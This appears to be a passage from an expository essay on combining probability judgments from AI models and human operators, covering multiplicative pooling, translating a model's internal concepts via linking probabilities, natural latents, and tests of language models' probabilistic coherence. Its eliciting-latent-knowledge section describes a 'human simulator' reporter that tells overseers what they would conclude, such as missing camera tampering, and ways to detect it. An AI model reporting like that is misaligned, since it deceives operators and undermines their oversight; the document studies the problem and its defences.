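Sources may interpret even their shared information differently and so have different priors. Dietrich's more general formula is

π(H) ∝ p(H) × π₁(H)/p₁(H) × … × πₙ(H)/pₙ(H).

Each source now has to report both its prior and its posterior, or at least their ratio. Someone must also choose the group's prior p. Dietrich suggests a uniform or maximum-entropy prior, a prior chosen by an appointed person, or a pool of the sources' priors. Pooling priors is easier than pooling posteriors because the priors all rest on the same information, which removes one reason for giving the sources unequal weights.

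Dietrich favours geometric pooling for the priors because it is externally Bayesian. With geometric pooling, the group's posterior is also the same whether a piece of information reaches one source or all of them. Suppose two sources start with priors of 0.5 and 0.2 and both end at 0.7. Geometric pooling gives a group prior of 1/3 and a posterior of 0.916. Linear pooling gives a prior of 0.35 and a posterior of 0.921, and a uniform prior gives a posterior of 0.956. The choice of the group prior p matters less when the combined evidence is strong, and Dietrich suggests that one could then leave p out.

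Overlapping evidence is harder to handle. Information that everyone has belongs in the prior, but with three or more sources, some may have information in common that the others lack. Dietrich calls this subgroup information. He proves that when it exists, the sources' total evidence is not independent, even if the separate pieces of information are independent given each hypothesis.

The remedy is to divide out the evidence that the subgroup shares. Suppose that two models and the operators start from a common prior of 0.5, the operators have no further evidence, and both models assign an outage a probability of 0.7 because of the same sensor. The basic formula gives 0.845 because it counts the sensor twice. The corrected formula divides the product of the two models' opinions by the opinion that the sensor alone supports, which is 0.7, and so gives 0.7.

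For larger groups, Dietrich applies this correction repeatedly, starting with what the largest subgroups share. The method assumes that all the sources have a common prior, and each subgroup with its own shared information must identify that information and agree on an opinion based on it alone. If the only such subgroups in a panel of n climate experts are its physicists, its biologists and its meteorologists, the method needs n + 4 opinions: one from each expert, one from each of the three groups and one from the whole panel. In the worst case, every subgroup shares something, and n sources need 2ⁿ − 1 opinions. The number of intermediate opinions in the full calculation grows even faster, from 127 for three sources to more than two billion for five.

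It may be easier to find out what a shared sensor supports with models than with people, because one can run each model on that sensor's data alone, and people cannot set aside the rest of what they know as cleanly. But if the models also learned from the same training data, and the operators have not seen it, that data is subgroup information too, and changing the models' current inputs will not separate out its effect.

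## Translating a machine's concepts into its operators' propositions

Multiplicative pooling can use evidence that the operators don't understand, but it needs the model's probability for an outage. In the original grid example, the model gives a probability only for R, 0.6. Someone has to translate that into a probability for an outage before pooling it with the operators' 0.3.

### Exact and probabilistic translation

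Suppose the machine's events form a finite partition. Translation is exact if the operators' proposition is a union of cells in that partition. Each cell then either guarantees the proposition or excludes it, and the proposition's probability is the sum of the probabilities of the cells that guarantee it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes such a case. A machine tracks what is at each point in space, while a person distinguishes only whether a diamond is inside a vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. Each position of the diamond falls under one of the person's options, so a simple function turns the machine's description into the person's.

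If some cells leave the proposition open, we need a linking probability for each cell, which is the probability of the proposition given that cell. The probability of an outage is then

P(O) = P(O | M₁)P(M₁) + … + P(O | Mₖ)P(Mₖ).

In general, the linking probabilities form a table with one column for each machine cell and one row for each cell of the operators' partition. Every column sums to 1. In an exact translation, every entry is 0 or 1.

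A translation can consist of 0s and 1s and still be wrong. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) call a translation sound if it preserves the set of objects a term applies to. Translating "red" as "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" is not, because some red things are not the number one. A sound exact translation of a proposition must therefore express the same event.

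### The grid example with linking probabilities

Suppose the probability of an outage is 0.5 if the grid is in state R and 0.1 if it is not. The model's report then implies

P(O) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.34.

The linear pool is ½ × 0.3 + ½ × 0.34 = 0.32. This is below the threshold of 0.35, so the operators take no precautions. Without the linking probabilities, the pool could have been anywhere from 0.15 to 0.65.

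The model's report now affects the result, which it did not under the rules for filling gaps. If the model assigns R probability r, the pooled probability is 0.2 + 0.2r, so the operators take precautions whenever r is above 0.75.

The answer is only as good as the linking probabilities, however. Suppose the operators know only that the probability of an outage in state R is between 0.3 and 0.7:

| P(O given R) | Implied P(O) | Linear pool | Precautions |
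|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.26 | no |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.32 | no |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.35 | no (exactly at the threshold) |
| 0.7 | 0.46 | 0.38 | yes |

The pooled probability now ranges from 0.26 to 0.38, and the decision is open again. But the operators know they need to find out whether outages follow state R more than 60% of the time.

If the operators accept the linking probabilities 0.5 and 0.1, their own 0.3 for an outage is coherent only if they also give R a probability of 0.5. The linear pool for R is then 0.55, which translates to an outage probability of 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.32, the same as before. Linear pooling gives the same result whether one translates before or after pooling, as long as both sources use the same linking probabilities.

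### Where the linking probabilities come from

The most obvious source for a linking probability is the record of past days. If the model can identify the days the grid spent in state R, someone can count how many of them had outages. If 12 of 24 such days had outages, the usual 95% interval for the linking probability runs from about 0.3 to 0.7, as in the table. If 50 of 100 did, it runs from about 0.4 to 0.6, which would be just narrow enough to settle the decision if the other linking probability is 0.1.

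Past precautions can distort these counts. If the operators took fully effective precautions on half of the days in state R, the record would show outages on 25% of those days instead of 50%. The pooled probability would fall to 0.245, and the operators would mistake the effect of their precautions for evidence that R is fairly harmless.

Using a past frequency also assumes that R captures everything in the model's evidence that bears on outages. Suppose the model infers R today from an overheated transformer, which can also cause an outage by itself. The probability of an outage given R is then higher today than on an average day in state R, so the table's estimate is too low. The operators could avoid this assumption by recording how often outages followed each type of report, such as "R has probability 0.6", but they would need many more days of data.

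The operators don't understand R, so they can't estimate the linking probabilities from its meaning. Engineers might look at the sensor readings from days in state R and form an opinion about what was wrong with the grid, but they would then be starting to acquire the concept. If the model also assigns a probability to outages, it could supply the linking probabilities, but it would be simpler to use its outage probability directly.

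Linking probabilities can become inaccurate when conditions change, whoever supplies them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's anemometer jams and always shows "no wind". A capable model that learns of this will stop relying on the wind reading and infer the wind from the other measurements. A fixed table of linking probabilities can't adapt like this. On the grid, new transformers could change how often R leads to an outage, and retraining the model could change which event its internal state tracks.

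Testing a translation on past cases doesn't rule out such failures. Barbiero and colleagues propose running the model and translating its output, then checking whether a person who reasons from the translated input reaches the same conclusion. They point out that agreement on a sample doesn't guarantee agreement on new inputs, and that checking every input is infeasible. Even an image of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible configurations, or about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues show that the test becomes manageable if a few concepts carry all the information relevant to the task, but someone then has to establish that those concepts leave out nothing relevant.

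### Matching two models by their structure

An early proposal was to derive the table from the structure of the two models. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers an agent whose goal is defined in terms of one model of the world and may no longer be well defined once the agent adopts a better model. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms has no obvious meaning in a quantum model without clearly defined atoms. De Blanc uses a stochastic map that assigns each state of the new model a probability distribution over the states of the old one.

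In the paper's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor that it takes to have four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's procedure looks for a map in each direction so that either model can simulate the other. One translates a state into the other model, predicts the result of a step there, and translates the result back. The outcome should be as close as possible to the first model's own prediction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will see. The best result from ten runs of a simple search was:

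| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one, so the agent keeps its goal. The new middle position corresponds about equally to the two old middle positions.

This table has the same form as a table of linking probabilities, but the 0.503 means something different from the 0.5 in the grid example. Whether an outage happens in state R is a matter of fact, and one can count how often it does. Counting cannot show that the middle of a five-position corridor is "really" the second of four positions, because the old description is false whenever there are five positions. The 0.503 measures how well two structures fit together, which may be enough for carrying over a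 goal but gives no reason to expect anything to happen half the time.

The procedure also requires complete models on both sides, with the same possible actions and observations. The grid operators have no such model of their own thinking. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models, and presents it as a starting point rather than a solution.

### Natural latents

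*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) examines when an exact translation is guaranteed to exist. It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about some observable quantities but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly. For example, if we can observe only how the particles of a gas move, its temperature is a latent variable. Different latent variables can lead to exactly the same predictions, so Alice's may not correspond to anything in Bob's model.

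Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it satisfies two conditions, mediation and redundancy. Mediation means that the observables are probabilistically independent given the variable's value. Redundancy means that one can work out the value from each observable alone. Temperature comes close to being natural, because one can work it out from any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium, and the details of distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

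For example, suppose two weather stations each report a wind level from 1 to 4. Each station independently reports 1 or 2 with equal probability on calm days, and 3 or 4 with equal probability on stormy days. If one day in five is stormy, each of the four calm pairs of readings has probability 0.2, each of the four stormy pairs has probability 0.05, and mixed pairs never occur. Alice's latent variable, "calm or stormy", is natural because either station's reading reveals it and the readings are independent given its value.

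The main theorem requires Bob's latent variable to satisfy mediation, but it need not satisfy redundancy. For example, his variable might have three values: "stormy", "calm with level 1 at the first station" and "calm with level 2 at the first station". By the theorem, Alice's latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating variable he uses.

1. Suppose that some value of Bob's latent variable left it open whether the day was calm or stormy.
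2. Given that value, the first station could report a stormy level, and the second could report a calm one.
3. By mediation, the two readings are independent given that value, so this mixed pair would have positive probability.
4. But Bob, like Alice, gives mixed pairs probability 0. So every value of his latent variable settles whether the day is calm or stormy.

The table from Bob's terms to Alice's therefore contains only 0s and 1s. The guarantee holds only for natural latent variables. Bob could use either station's reading as his latent variable, because the readings are trivially independent once we know one of them. If Alice's latent variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, we must be able to work it out from either reading alone, which is redundancy. If Alice's and Bob's latent variables are both natural, each is a function of the other.

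If R were a natural latent variable over two groups of sensors, the operators could fully explain the connection between those groups only by using some concept that determines R, even if they had no word for it. But the theorem doesn't help if the operators have never tried to explain the sensors' readings, and it provides no linking probabilities for outages. It also doesn't identify the translation, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which latent variables.

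Real cases satisfy the conditions only approximately, so the theorem also has an approximate version, with errors measured in bits of entropy. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and notes which side came up more often in each batch. The bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side in the first batch is nearly redundant because the second batch almost always has the same one, leaving an average uncertainty of about 0.058 bits. The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority side to within about 0.12 bits, compared with 1 bit for complete ignorance.

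Such an average can hide a large error in particular cases. Almost all of Carol's uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. If she learns that her coin is one of these, she can infer much less about the majority side from its bias. An approximate translation can likewise work well on most days but fail on the few when the operators most need it.

### Translation between sources that disagree

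The theorem assumes that the two agents agree about the observables, but pooling starts from disagreement. If outages are among the observables, the operators and the model already violate this assumption by giving 0.3 and 0.34.

The agents can disagree about anything except the observables that define the latent variable. In the exact case, they can even disagree about how probable those observables are, because the proof for the weather stations used only the fact that Bob gives mixed pairs probability 0. If Alice thinks one day in five is stormy and Bob thinks three in five are, "calm or stormy" is still a function of Bob's latent variable, and they can pool their probabilities for a storm.

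This no longer works when every outcome has a nonzero probability, however small. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output always equals the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's hypothesis a tiny probability, so that about 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view. The entire message is approximately a natural latent variable for the first agent, while the second agent's natural latent variable is empty because there is no correlation between input and output to explain. The two latent variables therefore differ by a million bits, although the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the agents' predictions is only about 50 bits.

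Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but it is a huge disagreement by ordinary standards, since each agent gives the other's hypothesis odds of about one in 10¹⁵. One reader of the post objected that two such agents have very different evidence about the world, and that slightly different training data would not normally make two models disagree this much. This seems right. The counterexample rules out a general guarantee for agents who nearly agree, but it doesn't show that moderate disagreements usually prevent translation. The post also offers a partial repair, which builds the latent variable by redrawing each observable given the others. This limits how far apart the agents' latent variables can be, but the limit becomes looser as the number of observables grows.

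Another result applies to linear pools, which are mixtures of distributions. According to *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, if a latent variable is approximately natural over a mixture and stays so when the weights change, it is approximately natural over each distribution in the mixture. In the weather station example, "calm or stormy" meets this condition because it is natural whatever weights we give Alice and Bob. This suggests a test that doesn't require the sources to agree. One can pool their predictions about the observables, look for a latent variable that stays approximately natural when the weights change, and use it as a shared event. But both sources must still have probabilities for the same observables.

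Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation extends these ideas to models with many latent variables, each of which contributes to some of the observables. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that the theory scores a model by comparing the information in the latent variables that contribute to a set of observables with the information in that set. In a perfect model, the two amounts are equal for every set. If two models are perfect, each latent variable in one is a function of the corresponding latent variable in the other and the more general ones above it. The agreement theorem for natural latent variables is a special case of this result. Condensation works best when a single observation nearly determines the latent variables behind it, as when one data point shows roughly where the centre of its cluster is. *Condensation and relevance* notes that the theory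 also assumes agreement on a few given variables, so the main obstacle to using these results for pooling remains.

### Two translators that give the same answers

Training may not find a correct translation even if one exists. The Alignment Research Center named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" and describes its core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

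In Christiano and colleagues' example, a machine guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show if the machine carries out a given plan. Another part, the reporter, uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer.

Two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator maps the predictor's internal variables onto the concepts people use. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from only the plan and the video, and gives that as its answer.

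| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | diamond | "yes" | "yes" |
| A thief takes it openly | no diamond | "no" | "no" |
| A thief takes it and tampers with the camera undetectably | diamond | "no" | "yes" |

People can check only the cases in the first two rows, where the answers are the same. If they mislabel some training cases, the human simulator even fits their labels better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

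A human simulator would be particularly misleading in a pool because, when asked about an outage, it would return the operators' own probability of 0.3. The linear pool would then be 0.3 instead of 0.32, and the operators would think the model had independently confirmed their view. The error would be much larger under multiplicative pooling, which would count the operators' evidence twice. If outages happen on 10% of days and both sources give 0.3, the multiplicative pool is 0.62.

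Friedl and colleagues have since formalised the problem. They define a robustly capable agent as one that chooses the best policy under every change in conditions, and an honest answer as the value that the agent considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will simulate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions, no training method based only on behaviour can guarantee honesty. Such a method doesn't favour one robustly capable agent over another, so it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

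This result shows that a simulator is possible, not that one is likely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine or alter the model's internal workings. But in one respect the problem is harder than the theorem suggests, because Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables and language, and they set aside the case of an agent whose model contains nothing that corresponds to the question. Their definition of honesty is also too weak for pooling, which requires the model's probability. If the model gives an outage a probability of 0.34, its honest answer under their definition is that there will be no outage.

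ARC has looked for ways to favour the direct translator. *Prizes for ELK proposals* warned that searching for any map between the machine's variables and a person's might find the human simulator instead. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy from the submitted proposals, which was to reward reporters that are sensitive to what is actually happening. The camera can show the same thing when the diamond is safe and when a thief has taken it and hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while a direct translator can give different ones. But a reporter could also earn the reward by adding invented details that vary with the predictor's state.

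ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will really stay from those in which it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay. It proposes flagging predictions that arise in an unusual way inside the model, and this may not require a full translation of the model's concepts. Grid operators could use such a warning to stop relying on their linking probabilities for the day, but it wouldn't provide new ones.

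*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model under many levels of oversight and telling it which level applies. Its operators would then ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. The hope is that the model will learn how answers improve with better oversight and extend the pattern beyond the levels it has seen. Nobody can check the answers at the ideal level, so whether the model would extend the pattern correctly is the original question again.

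### Asking in the operators' words

The simplest alternative is to ask the model, "What is the probability of an outage tomorrow?" According to EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the most common way to investigate what a model knows is some variation on asking it what it thinks.

The argument for this approach is that both sources then give a probability for the same event, so any of the standard rules applies. If the model's own linking probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1, a faithful answer would be 0.34, and the pool would be 0.32 without anyone having to discover R. The model could also use evidence that a table based on R leaves out, such as the overheated transformer.

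Outages have a further advantage over the stolen diamond, because the operators find out the next day whether an outage occurred. They can train the model on past outcomes instead of on their own opinions, as well as correct its answers against those outcomes. A reporter that only simulated the operators would then do worse than a direct translator whenever the model knew more than they did. The two reporters are much harder to tell apart on propositions that nobody can check afterwards, such as whether a buried cable has begun to corrode.

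One objection is that a language model attached to the grid model might repeat the usual outage rate, or what an engineer would typically say, without using the system's information about R. The operators can look for signs of this without understanding R. With linking probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, the answer should rise from 0.1 to 0.5 as the model's probability for R goes from 0 to 1, if the other evidence stays the same. If the answer stays near 0.3 instead, it does not depend on R. Experiments on how far real models' answers reflect their internal information have had mixed results, which need separate treatment.

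Another objection is that the model and the operators may use the same word for different events, as the two engineers did. Suppose the model's 0.34 is for any loss of supply, while the operators mean the loss of a whole district. If half of that 0.34 is for losing a whole district, the model's probability for the operators' event is 0.17 and the pool should be 0.235, not 0.32. The operators can reduce this risk by replacing the word with a condition they can check, such as "at least 5,000 customers will have no power for ten minutes or more between midnight and midnight". Comparing past answers with past outages can also reveal the mistake, because a model whose probabilities are for any loss of supply will seem to overestimate the chance of losing a whole district. For propositions without such a record, the operators may never notice the mistake.

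For an outage, it is therefore better to ask the model directly first and then check its answer against the linking probabilities. If the records give 0.34 and the model gives 0.1, at least one of the records, the model's answer and the assumption that R captures the relevant evidence is wrong. But operators who ask only about outages can miss other reasons why R matters, so they also have to decide which questions to ask.

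### Choosing events by what the decision depends on

Operators need pooled probabilities only for the events that a decision's payoffs depend on. Suppose again that an outage costs 100, and that precautions cost 35 and prevent the whole loss. The expected loss without precautions is 100 × P(O), so the operators need only the probability of an outage. If the pooled probability is 0.32, the expected loss is 32, which is less than the cost of precautions, so they aren't worth taking. R matters only as evidence about O, so the operators don't need a pooled probability for it.

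Choosing events by payoffs greatly reduces translation. The model may distinguish thousands of internal states, but the operators need to translate them only into "outage" and "no outage". Christiano and colleagues similarly argue that answers to quite narrow questions may be enough to define acceptable goals even for a very powerful AI. Choosing events this way also fixes the partition, so nobody can change a geometric or maximum-entropy pool by adding irrelevant distinctions.

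One could also translate the payoffs into the machine's terms, as de Blanc does with the agent's goal. Without precautions, the expected loss is 50 in state R and 10 outside it. The model assigns R a probability of 0.6, so the overall expected loss is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34, the same as when the probability is translated first. Both methods require the same linking probabilities.

The operators may have no word for some of the relevant events. Suppose that state R wears out equipment even when there is no outage, at a cost of 20, and that the precautions would also prevent this wear. The payoffs now depend on three cells: an outage, R without an outage, and neither. The model's probability for R without an outage is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The operators' probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, if they accept the linking probabilities, so the linear pool is 0.275. The expected loss without precautions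 is 100 × 0.32 + 20 × 0.275 = 37.5, so the operators should now take the precautions. Asking the model only about outages would have led to the wrong decision, even if its answer was honest.

An event on which no payoff depends can still matter if the operators could learn about it before they act. In the simpler case where R causes no wear, suppose the model's report tomorrow morning will show for certain whether the grid is in state R, in time for the operators to take precautions. They would pay 35 for precautions if it is, and accept an expected loss of 10 if it is not. With the pooled probability of 0.55 for R, the expected cost is 0.55 × 35 + 0.45 × 10 = 23.75. Deciding today would cost 32, so waiting for the report is worth up to 8.25, even if the operators never find out what R is.

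## What is known about the concepts and probabilities of AI models

The operators can get a number to pool by asking the model for the probability of an outage, but every pooling rule treats that number as part of one coherent set of credences. Experiments on current language models show how coherent their stated probabilities are. Researchers have also looked inside models for probabilities that don't appear in their answers and for concepts, like R, that people have no words for.

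### Coherence over related events

A set of probabilities is incoherent exactly when somebody could bet against it and profit whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the guaranteed profit to measure incoherence. They showed models a stock's returns over 60 days and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability that the next day's return would fall in various ranges.

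In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to one range of returns, 0.3833 to the next, and 0.8167 to the two together, when coherence requires their sum, 0.7833. A gambler who bets on each range and against their union gains 0.0334 whatever the return is, or about 0.011 per unit staked. Making the three probabilities coherent also requires changing at least one of them by about 0.011 or more.

Across 15 models, the average profit ran from 0.002 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities need only tiny corrections to be coherent, while at least one probability in a set from Mistral Small 3.2 typically needs to change by about 20 percentage points. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate, although the models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence.

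Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions for GPT-OSS-120B. Its answers became less coherent when they added events that linked two stocks, and when they added most kinds of irrelevant remarks, such as a mention that the person asking had a gut feeling of 70%. Averaging repeated answers hardly helped, because 95% of them were identical each time. The incoherence almost disappeared when a single query listed all 14 events for the next day.

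The law of total probability matters most for translation, because it converted the model's 0.6 for R into 0.34 for an outage. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested whether the probabilities given by seven models satisfy it. Each problem supplied records, such as an inspection log containing evidence about which of three faults is present. The model then answered separate questions about the probability of an event, of each hidden cause, and of the event given each cause. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the event probability the model gave directly differed by less than 2 percentage points on average from the one calculated from its other answers.

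Other models had larger gaps, which Potash measures in log-odds. To see how these gaps could affect a pool, suppose a model's own linking probabilities imply a probability of 0.34 for an outage, but its direct answer is higher by the average gap.

| Model | Average gap | Direct answer | Linear pool with the operators' 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
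| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.36 |

The calculated probability of 0.34 gives a pooled probability of 0.32, so the operators take no precautions. A gap as large as Gemini's would raise the pooled probability to the threshold of 0.35, and one as large as Haiku's would raise it above the threshold.

Potash also reworded some of the questions. GLM 5.3 and Gemini have the same average gap, but GLM 5.3's gaps mostly scatter around zero as the wording changes, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Gemini's gaps scatter around values other than zero, which averaging doesn't remove. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the operators could use this test to spot unreliable answers without waiting for outages. They still couldn't tell from the test which answer to pool. When Gemini's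 two answers were far apart, the calculated one was closer to the truth 64% of the time, while for Haiku and DeepSeek V4-Pro the direct answer had the smaller average error.

Pooling can be difficult even when the two events are an event and its negation. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave two systems 160 texts, each of which fits exactly one of three labels. One system, Jev, is a commercial "decision model" that returns a probability instead of text. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, is an ordinary language model. One can get a probability from it by reading off the probability it gives to "yes" as its next word, or by asking it to write one down.

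| | Average gap between 1 and the sum for a label and its negation | Average sum for the three labels, asked separately |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.14 |
| Qwen, next-word probability | 0.293 | 0.71 |
| Qwen, written probability | 0.122 | 1.03 |

Qwen, judged by its next-word probabilities, rejected both a label and its negation in 196 of 480 cases. Jev did better on negations, but it gave single labels too much probability, and the excess adds up over three labels. Putting all the questions in one request worked for GPT-OSS-120B but made no difference to Jev, so it is not a general remedy.

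Well-known tests may make models look more coherent than they are. People often commit the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models committed it on at most 10% of the English items. Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026), in *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, found that GPT-5 almost always gave an event and its negation probabilities that summed to 1. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, quotes that study's violation rates as 18.8% for GPT-5 and 58.5% for people.

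*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports that Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of a conjunction problem in its original wording and incorrectly in all 500 trials of an edited version. Jev may have learned the answer to the original problem without learning the rule behind it, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

The way questions are asked also affects the probabilities that models give to conjunctions. Jhang asked models about two events and their compounds, either in separate calls or all in one call. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and two settings of Gemini 3.8 Flash, separate calls raised the conjunction's probability relative to that of its less likely part by an average of 2.3 to 3.4 percentage points. This doesn't show that separate calls make models more often rate a conjunction as more probable than its less likely part.

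Earlier studies found the same kinds of problem in models that are now obsolete. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' judgments deviated from the rules of probability in systematic ways, as people's do. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied ten logical checks to forecasters built on models up to OpenAI's o1-preview. Forecasters that passed more of the checks also tended to forecast better. But correcting a forecaster's answers to pass some checks did not improve its results on the others or its accuracy. Making a model's reported probabilities more coherent may therefore not make them better informed.

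### Dividing the same possibilities differently

Models, like people, also tend to change the probability they give an event when the list of possibilities changes. Noh, Hong and Kang (2026), in *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A*, tested decision models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. For a question about where a guitar was relative to a dog, the smallest model gave 0.98 to the correct answer, "upper left". When the researchers merged that option with "bottom right", the model gave the merged option only 0.31, even though it includes "upper left".

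Across 3,427 merged options, the probability this model gave the merged option was on average 11.5 percentage points lower than the sum of the probabilities it gave the parts. In 31% of cases, the merged option received at least 5 points less than its most probable part alone. The largest model, with 26 billion parameters, still had a shortfall of 5.4 points. Ordinary training on correct answers raised the smallest model's accuracy but left its shortfall at 12.3 points.

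For the smallest model, the geometric mean of the parts' weights predicted the weight of a merged option much better than their sum did. In the earlier example, a model gave an outage 0.2, normal running 0.08 and reserve power 0.72. Relative to an outage, normal running has a weight of 0.4 and reserve power a weight of 3.6, so their geometric mean is 1.2. If the operators merged these two options into "no outage" and the model followed this pattern, it would give an outage 1/2.2 ≈ 0.45 instead of 0.2. The linear pool with the operators' 0.6 would rise from 0.40 to 0.53. As with human assessors, McConway's theorem does not prevent this change.

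The direction of the effect varies. Jev's probabilities for three separate labels sum to more than 1, as people's usually do, while Qwen's next-word probabilities sum to less than 1. To correct for the number of cells, an operator would therefore have to measure the bias of the particular model and question format.

Noh and colleagues reduced this incoherence by training models on regrouped versions of each question, using the same underlying probabilities as the target for every version. For the smallest model, the average distance between its answers to a regrouped question and the sums of its original answers fell from 14.8 to 5.8 points, with no loss of accuracy. This kind of incoherence therefore depends partly on training, and later models may have less of it.

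For now, operators should not treat a model's answers to different question formats as one opinion when they pool them. They can choose the partition their decision depends on, present it as a single multiple-choice question, and use the same question every day. The answers then sum to 1, and the operators can correct them against past outages. If they also ask a question that divides an outage into finer cases, and the probabilities of those cases add up to a different total, the model's probability for an outage is uncertain by about the difference. The strongest models in Potash's tests are coherent enough for this uncertainty to be small, at least when the prompt contains the relevant evidence.

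### Probabilities in internal states

A model's reported probabilities might be incoherent even if its internal probabilities are coherent. Qwen's next-word probabilities for a label and its negation sum to less than 1, while its written probabilities for them sum to slightly more than 1. If Qwen has a settled probability for each label, at least one of these methods measures it inaccurately.

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model's internal states can be beliefs at all. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria, which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

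- Accuracy: on subjects where we can expect the model to be well informed, the state should usually represent truths as true.
- Coherence: the values for logically related propositions should fit together.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the state should work across different subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in producing its answers.

A state could meet the first criterion and still be useless for pooling. For example, a state that tracked outages accurately but played no part in the model's answers might be a by-product of the sensor data. It could stop tracking outages after a change that didn't affect the answers.

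Researchers usually look for such states with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). In an early study, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true from false sentences and reported accuracies of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on the negations of similar statements. These probes therefore lacked both coherence and uniformity.

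Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to build coherence into their method, which looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities summing to 1, without giving both ½. It needs no examples labelled true or false. But many features other than truth satisfy these conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*, added irrelevant words to the prompts and found that the method could pick out which word was present rather than the truth. When the prompt mentioned a character's opinion, the method could pick out that opinion instead, which is the internal counterpart of the human simulator.

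Later results are more encouraging. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negations by distinguishing two directions in the activations. One separates true from false in the same way for all statements, while the other reverses when the statement contains a negation. A probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two. Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), addressed the criterion of use. They made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false by shifting its activations along a direction found with a probe.

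A model's internal states can also contain information that its answers leave out. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) compared how well a probe of the model's internal states and the model's own output probabilities ranked correct answers to factual questions above incorrect ones. The probe did better in all three models tested, by an average of 40%. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer first, but the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

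None of these results shows that a model has an internal credence in the sense that pooling requires. The probes learn from statements that are already true or false, so a value of 0.6 measures how closely the activations resemble those for true statements. For a future event, such as an outage tomorrow, the model may represent the evidence without assigning the event a probability. The value also depends on the probe, since two probes that classify the same statements correctly can give very different values to a statement between the clear cases.

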